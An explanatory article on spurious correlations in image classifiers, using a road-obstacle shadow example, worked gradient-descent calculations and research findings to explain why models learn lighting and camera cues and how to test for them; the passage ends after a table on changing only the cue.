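# Shadows, lighting and other spurious correlations in vision models, and why fixed errors return after retraining

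## What spurious correlations are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. In images, the cue may be a shadow, the brightness of the scene, the background, or the traces of a particular camera. A model can score well by using the cue and ignoring the object, then fail on images where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. Researchers also call this shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

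### The tank story

The best-known example of a spurious correlation is probably fiction. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reproduces the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed in 1992. In this story, the US Army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks partly hidden behind the trees, and trained an early neural network to tell the two sets apart. The network did well, even on photographs from both sets that it had not been trained on, but it failed totally on a fresh batch from the same wood. Someone then noticed that the pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the pictures with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned the difference between "a woods with and without shadows".

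Much less of the story is documented. In 2013 Edward Fredkin, who had worked on computer vision in the early 1960s, wrote in an email that the story came from him. He recalled hearing a speaker in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, show how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up in the audience and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked this.

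Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected the retellings and judges the rest a legend. None of them leads back to a primary source, and almost every detail varies, including the decade, the army, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud, and whether the giveaway was the sky, the angle of the shadows or two rolls of film developed differently. The best candidate for the subject of the talk is work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, but it does not match the story's ending, in which the method fails. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and an early report on this line of work describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the photographs. Branwen suspects that people repeated Fredkin's question until it became a statement. The negative finding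 is solid, since nobody has produced the experiment. The account of the origin is less certain because it rests on a fifty-year-old memory and on the assumption that the talk Fredkin heard was about that project.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Branwen, describes a project that photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and varied from day to day, so they differed between classes. The resulting classifier performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affect the answer, revealed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

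### Ten thousand road images

A classifier is a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Suppose an engineer wants one that decides whether the road ahead is clear or has an obstacle, and collects 10,000 images.

| Images | Number | Answer of the rule "shadow means obstacle" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, with shadow | 4,500 | Obstacle | 100% |
| Obstacle, without shadow | 500 | Clear | 0% |
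| Clear road, with shadow | 500 | Obstacle | 0% |
| Clear road, without shadow | 4,500 | Clear | 100% |

The obstacle is the core feature, the part of the image that makes the label correct. The rule in the table is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. It classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images (90%) correctly. It misclassifies the other 1,000, the counterexample images, in which the cue points to the wrong label.

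An ordinary test doesn't reveal this, because engineers usually set aside a random part of their images for testing. A random 2,000 would contain about 900, 100, 100 and 900 images of the four kinds, and the shadow rule would again score about 90%. A model that looks for the obstacle and errs at random one time in ten would also score about 90%. Their scores differ only when the proportions change. On a test set with 500 images of each kind, the shadow rule drops to 50%, no better than guessing, while the other model stays at 90%.

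*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or use location. The network used location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. The training images could not have shown that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network, which is built to detect a pattern wherever it appears, could not have taken this shortcut, so a network's design matters as well as its data.

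The strength of such a cue is simple to compute. By Bayes' rule,

P(obstacle | shadow) = P(obstacle) × P(shadow | obstacle) / P(shadow) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Seeing a shadow raises the probability of the answer "obstacle" from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a correlation as spurious when a fuller version of this ratio, which also takes the core features into account, is well above 1 in the training data and equal to 1 in the test data. On roads where shadows fall equally often on obstacles and on clear asphalt, a shadow carries no information, so a model that relies on it is guessing.

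Because the overall accuracy hides the failure, researchers measure accuracy separately for each group. A group is all images that share one label and one value of the cue, such as "clear road, with shadow", so the table has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies. It is 0% for the shadow rule and 90% for the model with random errors.

Real networks rarely follow a shortcut as strictly as the rule in the table, but the gap can still be large. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy in testing but reached only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every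 training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but had not learned a rule that carried over to new exceptions.

Those results are seven years old, but the measure is still used and the problem persists. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained models on data with planted cues and found that when the cue was simple, they relied on it almost exclusively and did badly on the minority groups. One of the simple cues was the brightness of the background, which is close to what Fredkin had in mind. Branwen had guessed that a modern network would be much less likely to fall for brightness, since engineers routinely standardise it or vary it at random during training. The finding and the guess can both be true, because those precautions only help when someone takes them. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate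 Bias* (2026) applies worst-group accuracy to models that match images with text, and reaches the conclusion in its title. One of its two benchmarks, UrbanCars, has two cues, the scenery and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. With two labels, that makes eight groups instead of four, and each further two-valued cue doubles the number.

Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious". A shadow in a photograph does not cause the label "obstacle", since painting it out would not remove the obstacle. But obstacles do cast shadows, so the correlation is not a coincidence and can be useful. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Neither causes the other, but both follow the moon, so one predicts the other fairly well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed,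 only 12 defined spuriousness causally. The most common definition, in 126 papers, was that the correlation did not generalise to new data. Others called a correlation spurious because the cue was irrelevant to the task, because it was harmful, or because a human would not use it.

For someone who maintains a road model, the sense of "spurious" that matters is failure to generalise to new data. But Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. A shadow cue might hold on every road in one city in July and fail in another city in December. Whether the cue is spurious then depends on where and when the car will drive, and somebody has to decide that before any test can begin.

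### Three problems that look alike

Suppose the road model misses an obstacle at dusk. Perhaps the obstacle cast no visible shadow, and the model treated that as a sign of a clear road. Perhaps the low sun shone into the lens and washed the obstacle out. Or the training images may all have been taken in the middle of the day. The miss would look the same in an error log in each case, but each cause needs a very different repair.

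When a cue misleads a model, the image is still readable and a person would see the obstacle at once, but the model has tied its answer to something other than the obstacle. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a simple example of a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A model could learn colour instead of shape and make no mistakes until it was shown a blue square.

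When glare, darkness or dirt destroys the input, the image no longer contains enough information to recognise the obstacle. People who label driving images face the same problem. *ACDC* (2021), a collection of driving images from fog, night, rain and snow, marks regions as "invalid" if nobody can identify their content with certainty from the image alone. For *MUSES* (2024), Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues had annotators label each of 2,500 images twice. The annotators first used only the camera image, then revised their labels using further evidence, such as laser measurements of distance, neighbouring video frames and footage of the same place in clear daytime weather. The data set records a region as difficult where the camera image alone gave them no answer or the wrong one. A usable test for an unreadable input is therefore whether a careful person can name the object from the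 camera image alone.

In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation of Tesla's camera-based driver assistance over nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), glare or airborne matter such as dust had degraded the cameras' view, and in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect this or to alert the driver until immediately before impact. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility, which is a different fault from braking for a shadow on a clear road.

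A missing lighting condition is a different problem from a spurious correlation. Headlights may make a night road quite readable, but a model trained only on daylight images has had no chance to learn what an obstacle looks like at night. Both problems are distribution shifts, which are differences between the images a model trained on and those it meets in use. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles et al., 2021) distinguishes the two by which probability changes. With a spurious correlation, the probability of the label given the cue changes, so P(obstacle | shadow) is 0.9 in the engineer's images and might be 0.5 on the road. When a condition is missing, its own frequency changes, as when night makes up 0% of the training images and perhaps 30% of the driving. A condition that is present but rare is a milder form of the same problem.

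More data helps far more in one of these cases than in the others. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes noise inherent in an observation from uncertainty that enough data would remove. Glare that hides the obstacle is inherent noise, and no number of training images will recover what it hides, so the car needs another sensor or needs to slow down. Night driving is the kind of uncertainty that more data would remove, in this case night images. The shadow fits neither description well. The model has trained on thousands of shadows, nearly all with the label it predicts, so it may well be confidently wrong. Another 90,000 images in the old proportions would leave the shadow rule at 90%. More counterexample images would help, as would a method that gives more weight to the existing ones.

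One photograph can combine all of this. Low sun lengthens shadows, causes glare, and rarely appears in images collected during office hours.

### Training, retraining and "regression"

To follow what happens when an engineer repairs such a model, it helps to know roughly what is inside. A neural network turns the pixels of an image, layer by layer, into features, which are numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and gives an answer. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features, and most have no name. Suppose, though, that the road model had just two, one for shadow and one for a solid object, each either 0 or 1, and that its final layer computed

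score = 3 × shadow + 1 × object − 2,

answering "obstacle" when the score is above zero. An obstacle without a shadow scores −1, and the model answers "clear". A clear road with a shadow scores +1, and the model answers "obstacle". This is exactly the shadow rule, even though the network has a perfectly good feature for the object. Swap the 3 and the 1, and it gets all four groups right.

Training sets these numbers through a procedure called gradient descent, which tends to pick up simple cues early. It starts from more or less arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the average error over the training images. The 1,000 counterexample images count for one tenth of that average.

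Retraining means producing a new version of a model, either by training from the start or by fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on further data. Engineers often fine-tune even to produce a first version. They take a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs and adapt it to their own smaller set, often with the early layers frozen. Last-layer retraining keeps all the learned features and retrains only the final linear layer. That would be enough to swap the 3 and the 1 in the two-feature example, but it would not be enough for a network that had never formed a feature for the object.

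"Regression" has two unrelated meanings here. In statistics, it means predicting a quantity. Kendall and Gal use it this way when they write about depth regression, which estimates how far away each point in an image is. In software engineering, a regression is a loss of performance after an update. This second meaning is the one relevant to retraining, and it is not always precise. In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* that Tesla's internal documents frequently used "regressions" as a metric, and asked the company how it defined the term and whether the definition had changed over time.

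One exact way to count regressions is by negative flips, the images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all test images. Suppose the old road model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and the new one gets 9,600. The new model may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200, a negative flip rate of 2%. If all 200 new errors and none of the corrections are among the 500 images of clear road with shadow, accuracy on that group has fallen by 40 percentage points while overall accuracy has risen by one.

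## How training makes a model rely on shadows and lighting

Training reduces a model's average error, whether the model does this by detecting the obstacle or the shadow it casts. The shadow predicts the correct label on 90% of the road images, so a model that learns to use it eliminates most of its initial error. It is harder to explain why networks so often keep relying on the shadow when the obstacle is in the same image and predicts the label perfectly.

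### One step of gradient descent

Logistic regression is a single-layer model that scores an image the same way a network's final layer does, and it predicts "obstacle" if the score is above zero. In this example, the label y is +1 for an obstacle and −1 for a clear road. The core feature c equals the label in every image. The shadow feature s is +3 with a shadow and −3 without one, and its sign matches the label in 90% of images. The 3 makes the shadow the bigger signal, as it would be if the shadow darkened more pixels than the obstacle fills.

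For one image, the margin is

m = y × (w_c × c + w_s × s),

where w_c and w_s are the two weights. It is positive when the answer is right. Logistic regression minimises the average over all images of the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right.

Gradient descent starts here from zero weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. At zero weights every image has m = 0, and each image pushes a weight by half the product of its label and the feature. The average pushes are

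core: ½ × 1 = 0.5

shadow: ½ × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2.

So after one step the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.4, whatever the step size. A step size of 2 makes them 1 and 2.4. An obstacle with a shadow then scores 1 + 2.4 × 3 = 8.2, and the model correctly outputs "obstacle". An obstacle without a shadow scores 1 − 7.2 = −6.2, and the model wrongly outputs "clear". A clear road with a shadow scores −1 + 7.2 = 6.2, and the model wrongly outputs "obstacle". The model therefore misclassifies every counterexample image, and its accuracy is 90%.

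The shadow's size affects the score twice, because a larger shadow feature gets a larger push on its weight during training, and that weight then multiplies the feature. If the shadow had been size 1, like the core feature, its weight would have been 0.8, and an obstacle without a shadow would have scored 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is correct. The score turns negative, and therefore wrong, once the shadow's size exceeds only about 1.12.

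Continuing the calculation, with the same step size, gives the following.

| Step | Core weight | Shadow weight | Score of an obstacle without a shadow | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 | −6.2 | Clear |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.80 | −4.2 | Clear |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.22 | −2.3 | Clear |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.71 | −0.5 | Clear |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.46 | +0.4 | Obstacle |

The model corrects itself because the images it already gets right by a wide margin have almost no further effect on the weights. At the second step, each counterexample image affects the weights more than 3,000 times as strongly as an ordinary one. The counterexamples raise the core weight and lower the shadow weight, and with enough further training the shadow's share of the score becomes negligible. The shortcut is temporary in this toy case, but it often persists in real networks.

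### Simple cues come first

In the toy case, the model receives both features as inputs. A real network has to compute its features from pixels, and detecting an obstacle takes more computation than detecting a dark patch. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency to rely on whatever is easiest to compute.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made the idea testable by defining a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, the networks' outputs hardly changed, although one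 of the same networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

A second experiment, on synthetic data, is closer to the shadow problem. The simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complicated ones predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy in testing. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks reached 100%. So the presence of a cue can lower a model's accuracy, even on test data just like the training data. The data was built to produce these extreme results, and the choice between features is usually less clear-cut in photographs.

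In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain why the network doesn't pick up the second feature later. Once the network classifies images correctly, they stop pushing on its weights. Suppose that the shadow in the toy case agreed with the label in every image. After one step, the weights would be 1 and 3 and every margin would be 10. The push on the core weight would have dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.0001, so that weight would barely grow any further. They formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified setting with two features of different strength and a very wide network.

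The simplest demonstration uses two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, a network needs both the horizontal and the vertical position to separate the classes, and it learns a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, so that the horizontal position alone is enough to separate them. The network then ignores the vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard regularisation methods made the network use it.

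In the toy case, counterexample images prevent starvation because they keep changing the model's weights after the other images have stopped doing so. The number of counterexamples therefore matters a good deal. They make up 10% of the road data, but waterbirds on land are only about 1% of the Waterbirds training images.

Simplicity is part of what makes a cue easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each carried information about the label. When both were equally informative, a standard network relied more on the larger shape. If the size difference was large enough, it did so even when the larger shape was less informative.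 On Waterbirds, the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or removing the scenery's colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings.

For very wide networks trained on squared error, theory describes fairly exactly how fast the network learns a cue. The training data splits into independent directions, each with a number λ, and the remaining error in a direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t is the training time. In the toy data, one direction is nearly all shadow, with λ of about 9.7, and the other is mostly core feature, with λ of about 0.3, so the model learns the shadow direction about 29 times as fast. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that when most training images share a cue, that cue belongs to the directions with large λ.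 They also checked this on small image networks. On Waterbirds, the directions learned fastest responded to the scenery.

### When more training does not help

The model in the toy case recovered because the core feature predicted the label perfectly, training continued long enough, and the model could classify the counterexample images correctly only by using that feature. Real projects regularly violate each of these conditions.

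Take the core feature first. Obstacles are sometimes small, distant or half hidden, so a network's reading of them is noisy. Suppose it were right in only 80% of images, with errors unrelated to the shadow. When the two features disagree, the shadow is then right with probability

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The model does best on the training distribution by relying on the shadow, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the core feature. More training on such images will not change that. Fixing the problem requires a more accurate reading of the obstacle or different data.

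Stopping training early has a similar result for a more ordinary reason. After four steps, the toy model still fails on every counterexample image, and its overall accuracy is still 90%, as it was after one step. An engineer who stopped there could not tell from the accuracy that a fifth step would make a difference.

Memorisation is the most troublesome of the three because it persists even with perfect core features and very long training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same toy case as the one above. Their core feature equals the label, so a model using it alone would score 100%. Their shortcut, of size 10, agrees with the label 90% of the time. They added 298 features of pure random noise and trained on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified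 every training example correctly, but it got less than 40% right, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The model can also use the noise to fit counterexamples. If it copies one example's 298 noise values into its weights, that example's score rises by about 298. Any other example's score typically rises or falls by only about 17, because its noise is unrelated and mostly cancels. The model can therefore classify each counterexample correctly on its own and keep using the shortcut for everything else. The training error is then close to zero, and nothing pushes the model towards the core feature. In a photograph, grain, scratches and accidental details of the scene can serve as the noise. This is presumably how the Waterbirds network fit its training exceptions but still failed on new ones.

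Puli and colleagues attribute training's preference for a shortcut plus memorised exceptions over one perfect feature to a known tendency of logistic regression. On data that it can separate completely, gradient descent moves towards the solution that achieves a given margin on every example with the smallest weights. A shortcut of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to do what the core feature does with a weight of 1, and memorising a few exceptions adds little to the weights. They prove that training favours the shortcut if it is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise dimensions. The model in their experiment had fewer weights than training examples, so the problem is not confined to very large networks.

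Lim and colleagues accept that this tendency exists but show that it cannot be the only cause. Their analysis uses squared error, and in it the shortcut keeps its influence because images within a group vary. In a simple version of their formula, with group centres at right angles and of length 1, the final weight for a group is

p / (v + p),

where p is the group's share of the data and v is the average variance within groups. With v = 1, a group with 45% of the images, like the obstacles with shadows, gets a weight of 0.31, and a group with 5%, like the obstacles without, gets 0.05. If images within a group were nearly identical, both weights would be close to 1 and the imbalance would hardly matter. Photographs of roads vary enormously, so a model of road images is nearer the first case.

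This also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Hermann and colleagues prove that a purely linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, yet the linear model in the worked example above relies on the shadow from the start. Their proof concerns the function that training eventually reaches and assumes that images within a class barely vary, while the worked example describes only the first few steps. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, which also uses a linear model, the images vary widely with few exceptions to the shortcut, and the model continues to rely on it. The three results are consistent, but the proof gives little reason to expect a model trained on real photographs to avoid shortcuts.

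### The size of the steps

If a model's reliance on spurious cues depends on how much the counterexample images change its weights before it memorises them, then the learning rate, which is the step size of gradient descent, should matter. Engineers normally choose it for speed and stability. In 2025, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues reported in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large rates consistently made models less dependent on spurious cues.

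Researchers trained several kinds of network on data sets with a known spurious cue, including coloured digits, digits joined to photographs, faces and Waterbirds. In most experiments they trained each model until it classified every training image correctly, then measured its accuracy on images where the cue no longer helped, or on the group of images it classified least accurately. This accuracy rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. A high learning rate did as well as or better than other settings, such as batch size and regularisation, at producing networks that were both robust to the cue and easy to compress.

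The toy case illustrates the proposed mechanism. After one step of size 2, the counterexample images account for more than 99.9% of the total loss, because the model is confidently wrong about them. After one step of size 0.02, the model makes the same mistakes, but its scores are so close to zero that the counterexamples account for only 11%. A large learning rate makes scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut. The resulting confident errors dominate the next updates and break up the parts of the network that compute the shortcut. With a small rate, the errors don't dominate the updates in this way, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training closely tracked the model's eventual accuracy.

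The effect also appeared on ordinary photographs with no planted cue. Models trained at low learning rates relied more on backgrounds, colours and textures, while those trained at high rates relied more on the outlines of objects. The evidence for this pattern is broad, but Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation, and they leave data with several spurious cues to future work. Their analysis also concentrates on tasks where the core feature perfectly predicts the label. In the noisy case above, where relying on the shadow is the best policy, there is no reason to expect a higher learning rate to help. Still, the result means that two models trained on identical images can differ in how much they rely on a shadow just because their learning rates differed.

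### Why light is such an easy cue

Lighting is about as easy for a model to detect as any visual cue. It affects nearly every pixel, and a single linear layer can compute a scene's average brightness directly from the pixel values. A cast shadow is slightly harder to detect, but it is often larger than the object and looks much the same whether a tyre, a box or a dog casts it.

A cue must also correlate with the label, and lighting does because images are not a random sample of the world. The time of day affects both who is on the road and where the sun is. Season and place have similar effects, since snowploughs are photographed in flat winter light and beaches in glare. Data collection adds further correlations. If an engineer stages obstacles on a test track over two sunny afternoons but takes the clear-road images from months of ordinary driving, they unintentionally link sunshine to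 the label "obstacle".

Three camera settings also largely determine how bright a photograph is. Exposure is how long the camera lets in light, aperture is the width of the lens opening, and ISO speed is the sensitivity of the sensor. The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) gives their ranges in a large collection of Flickr photographs, including exposures from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second and ISO speeds from 50 to 3,200. The photographer or the camera's automatic mode chooses all three settings to suit the scene. A bird in flight calls for a short exposure and a candlelit dinner for a high ISO speed, so the settings carry information about what is in the picture.

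### Traces of the camera

Networks pick up this information. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict facts about the camera and the image file from its features. They covered the central 90% of each photograph so that the classifier couldn't rely on what the picture showed. With most encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the best encoders, it could also tell how strongly a file had been compressed or sharpened, with more than 80% accuracy on full images.

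A trace that can be read from the features doesn't necessarily affect the answers, so the researchers tested whether it did. They photographed 730 objects and scenes under the same conditions with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same scene in a collection. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query, but their accuracy could fall below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type. These encoders sometimes produced more similar features for different scenes taken with the same type of camera than for the same scene taken with different types.

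In the supplement, classifiers predicted camera settings more accurately from complete photographs than from partly covered ones. This suggests that the link may arise because camera settings correlate with image content. However, covering part of an image also removes pixels that carry the trace of those settings, so the missing content may not fully explain the lower accuracy.

In August 2026, some of the same researchers proposed ordinary shortcut learning as the cause. They argued that if camera settings or file processing correlate with what a picture shows, training a network to name the content rewards it for using the traces they leave. Large image collections already contain such correlations. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, JPEG compression strength varies somewhat with the class. In LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images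 from the web, camera settings correlate with topic.

To test cause and effect, the group recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and controlled how many images in each class received the setting assigned to that class. With 1,000 classes spread evenly across the settings, knowing the setting would at best narrow the choice to about 45 classes. Even so, the more consistently compression matched class, the more the trained networks depended on it, and the more accuracy they lost on test images without that link. When every training image had its class's assigned setting, the features of two different classes mixed almost completely, while images with different compression formed separate clusters.

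In the same experiment, all the models could detect compression after the first two of five blocks of layers. The trace of compression then faded in the deeper layers of the model trained on the original ImageNet, but grew clearer in the model trained on data that strongly linked compression to the labels. Relying on compression also made the second model more sensitive to whether an image had been resized, even though resizing was not linked to the labels.

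Because the compression had been added artificially, the group also studied correlations that arose from how photographers took their pictures. It drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from LAION and used the captions to sort the images into 6,238 topics. The sets differed in how strongly the camera's make, aperture, exposure and ISO speed correlated with the topic. Networks trained from scratch on the strongly correlated set recognised content less accurately and were more sensitive to camera type than those trained on the baseline set. Networks trained on the weakly correlated set did better than the baseline on both measures. The pattern held for three network designs. The three sets had a similar mix of topics but contained different photographs, so something besides the correlations could have contributed. Together with the compression experiment, the results are strong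 evidence that the correlation itself causes the harm.

Three routine alterations of the training images reduced the traces that encoders carry of how an image was taken and processed: randomly shifting the colours and brightness, turning some images grey, and blurring some. Ramos and colleagues had already suspected that encoders trained with such alterations carry fewer traces, and they confirmed it in their supplement by training the same caption-matching model with and without them. The alterations don't fully explain the differences between encoders, because one family, SigLIP, carries relatively few traces without heavy alterations. In the 2026 work, the alterations cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the compression setting from a standard ImageNet network from 37.3% to 30.7%, and roughly halved the effect of camera type on recognition. The network's ordinary accuracy fell from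 78.2% to 77.3%, but its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image rose, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

For a road model, these alterations would weaken the link between overall brightness and the label, but would have much less effect on the link between a cast shadow and the label. Brightening or greying a photograph changes the whole scene together, so the shadow stays darker than the asphalt around it and still coincides with an obstacle in 90% of the images.

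## Testing whether a model relies on a suspected cue

An engineer who already suspects shadows can test the road model in three steps:

1. Label every test image for the cue and compare accuracy between groups.
2. Change only the cue and count how many answers change.
3. Show the model the cue without the object.

Comparing groups takes the least work, but images with and without shadows differ in other ways, such as time of day. The other two steps are meant to remove those differences.

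### Accuracy by group

Labelling needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way, such as "a shadow falls on the lane within 30 metres of the car". A program can measure overall brightness by averaging the pixel values. The engineer then reports accuracy for each of the four groups.

A well-known labelling project of this kind dates from 2023. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had people annotate all 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and ticked which of sixteen factors set it apart. Two of the factors were brighter and darker lighting. Others included pose, background, colour, texture, size and whether something blocked the object. The researchers picked out the main factor for each image and measured

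error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

A model that gets 20% of all images wrong and 30% of the darker ones wrong has an error ratio of 1.5 for darkness. About 2,200 models had similar weaknesses despite very different designs and training methods. They had most trouble with unusual textures, unusual varieties of an object (such as a rare breed of dog) and objects partly hidden behind others. They did comparatively well on images that were brighter or darker than usual. Altering colours and brightness during training made a standard network more robust to darkness but more sensitive to pose.

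In the lighting results, "brighter" was the main factor in fewer than 1% of images, so its ratio is based on a few hundred images at most. A high ratio for darkness could mean that objects are hard to see in the dark or that models associate darkness with a different class.

### Reliance or plain difficulty in the dark

The road model's errors can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose it misses many obstacles that have no shadow, and most of the images of those obstacles come from night drives. The cause could be the missing shadow or the darkness.

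In an invented example, all images with shadows show daylight and all images without them show night. Images of clear roads help to separate reliance on shadows from difficulty in the dark. Reliance on a cue raises accuracy where the cue agrees with the label and lowers it where it doesn't. A model that relies on shadows should therefore do well on clear roads without shadows, even at night, while a model that struggles in the dark should do worse on them.

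| Group | Model that relies on shadows | Model that struggles in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, with shadow | 98% | 95% |
| Obstacle, without shadow | 70% | 75% |
| Clear road, with shadow | 72% | 94% |
| Clear road, without shadow | 97% | 78% |

Worst-group accuracy is similar for the two models, at 70% and 75%. A better measure of reliance is the average accuracy on the two groups where the cue agrees with the label, minus the average on the two where it doesn't. This difference is 97.5 − 71 = 26.5 percentage points for the model that relies on shadows and 86.5 − 84.5 = 2 points for the other. The effect of darkness, measured as the average accuracy on the two daylight groups minus the average on the two night groups, is 1.5 points for the first model and 18 for the second.

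The sign of each difference matters. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) uses a measure called the difference of classwise accuracy when the cue itself can't be altered. For each label, it takes the largest accuracy gap between groups, ignoring which group did better, and averages these gaps over the labels. The result is 26.5 points for the model that relies on shadows and 18 for the one that struggles in the dark, so a high value alone doesn't establish that a model relies on the cue.

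Even the signed comparison can mislead if a model defaults to "clear" when an image is too dark for it to detect anything. Such a model misses obstacles at night but classifies clear roads correctly, as would a model that relies on shadows. Overcast daylight images can distinguish these two causes because they are well lit but have no sharp shadows. If the model detects obstacles in them, darkness is the more likely cause of its misses at night.

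*PaniCar* (2025) shows why it helps to vary two conditions separately. Researchers filmed the same car ten times, at 15-minute intervals, as daylight faded. They ran four object detectors on the videos, with the car's emergency lights on or off. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed high when there was enough daylight, and also in the dark when the emergency lights were off. It became unstable only when the lights were flashing in the dark. If the lights had been on in every video, the researchers could easily have attributed the instability to darkness alone.

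### Changing only the cue

A more direct test is to take an image, flip the cue and leave everything else alone. On a road image, this means removing a shadow or adding one. Lee and colleagues define the bias-flipped misclassification rate as the share of correctly classified images that become wrong when only the cue changes:

rate = (images right before the change and wrong after it) / (images right before the change).

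Here is a small invented sample, with five images from each group.

| Original image | Change | Right before | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, with shadow | Remove shadow | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Obstacle, without shadow | Add shadow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear road, with shadow | Remove shadow | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear road, without shadow | Add shadow | 5 | 2 | 0 |
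| Total | | 15 | 5 | 4 |

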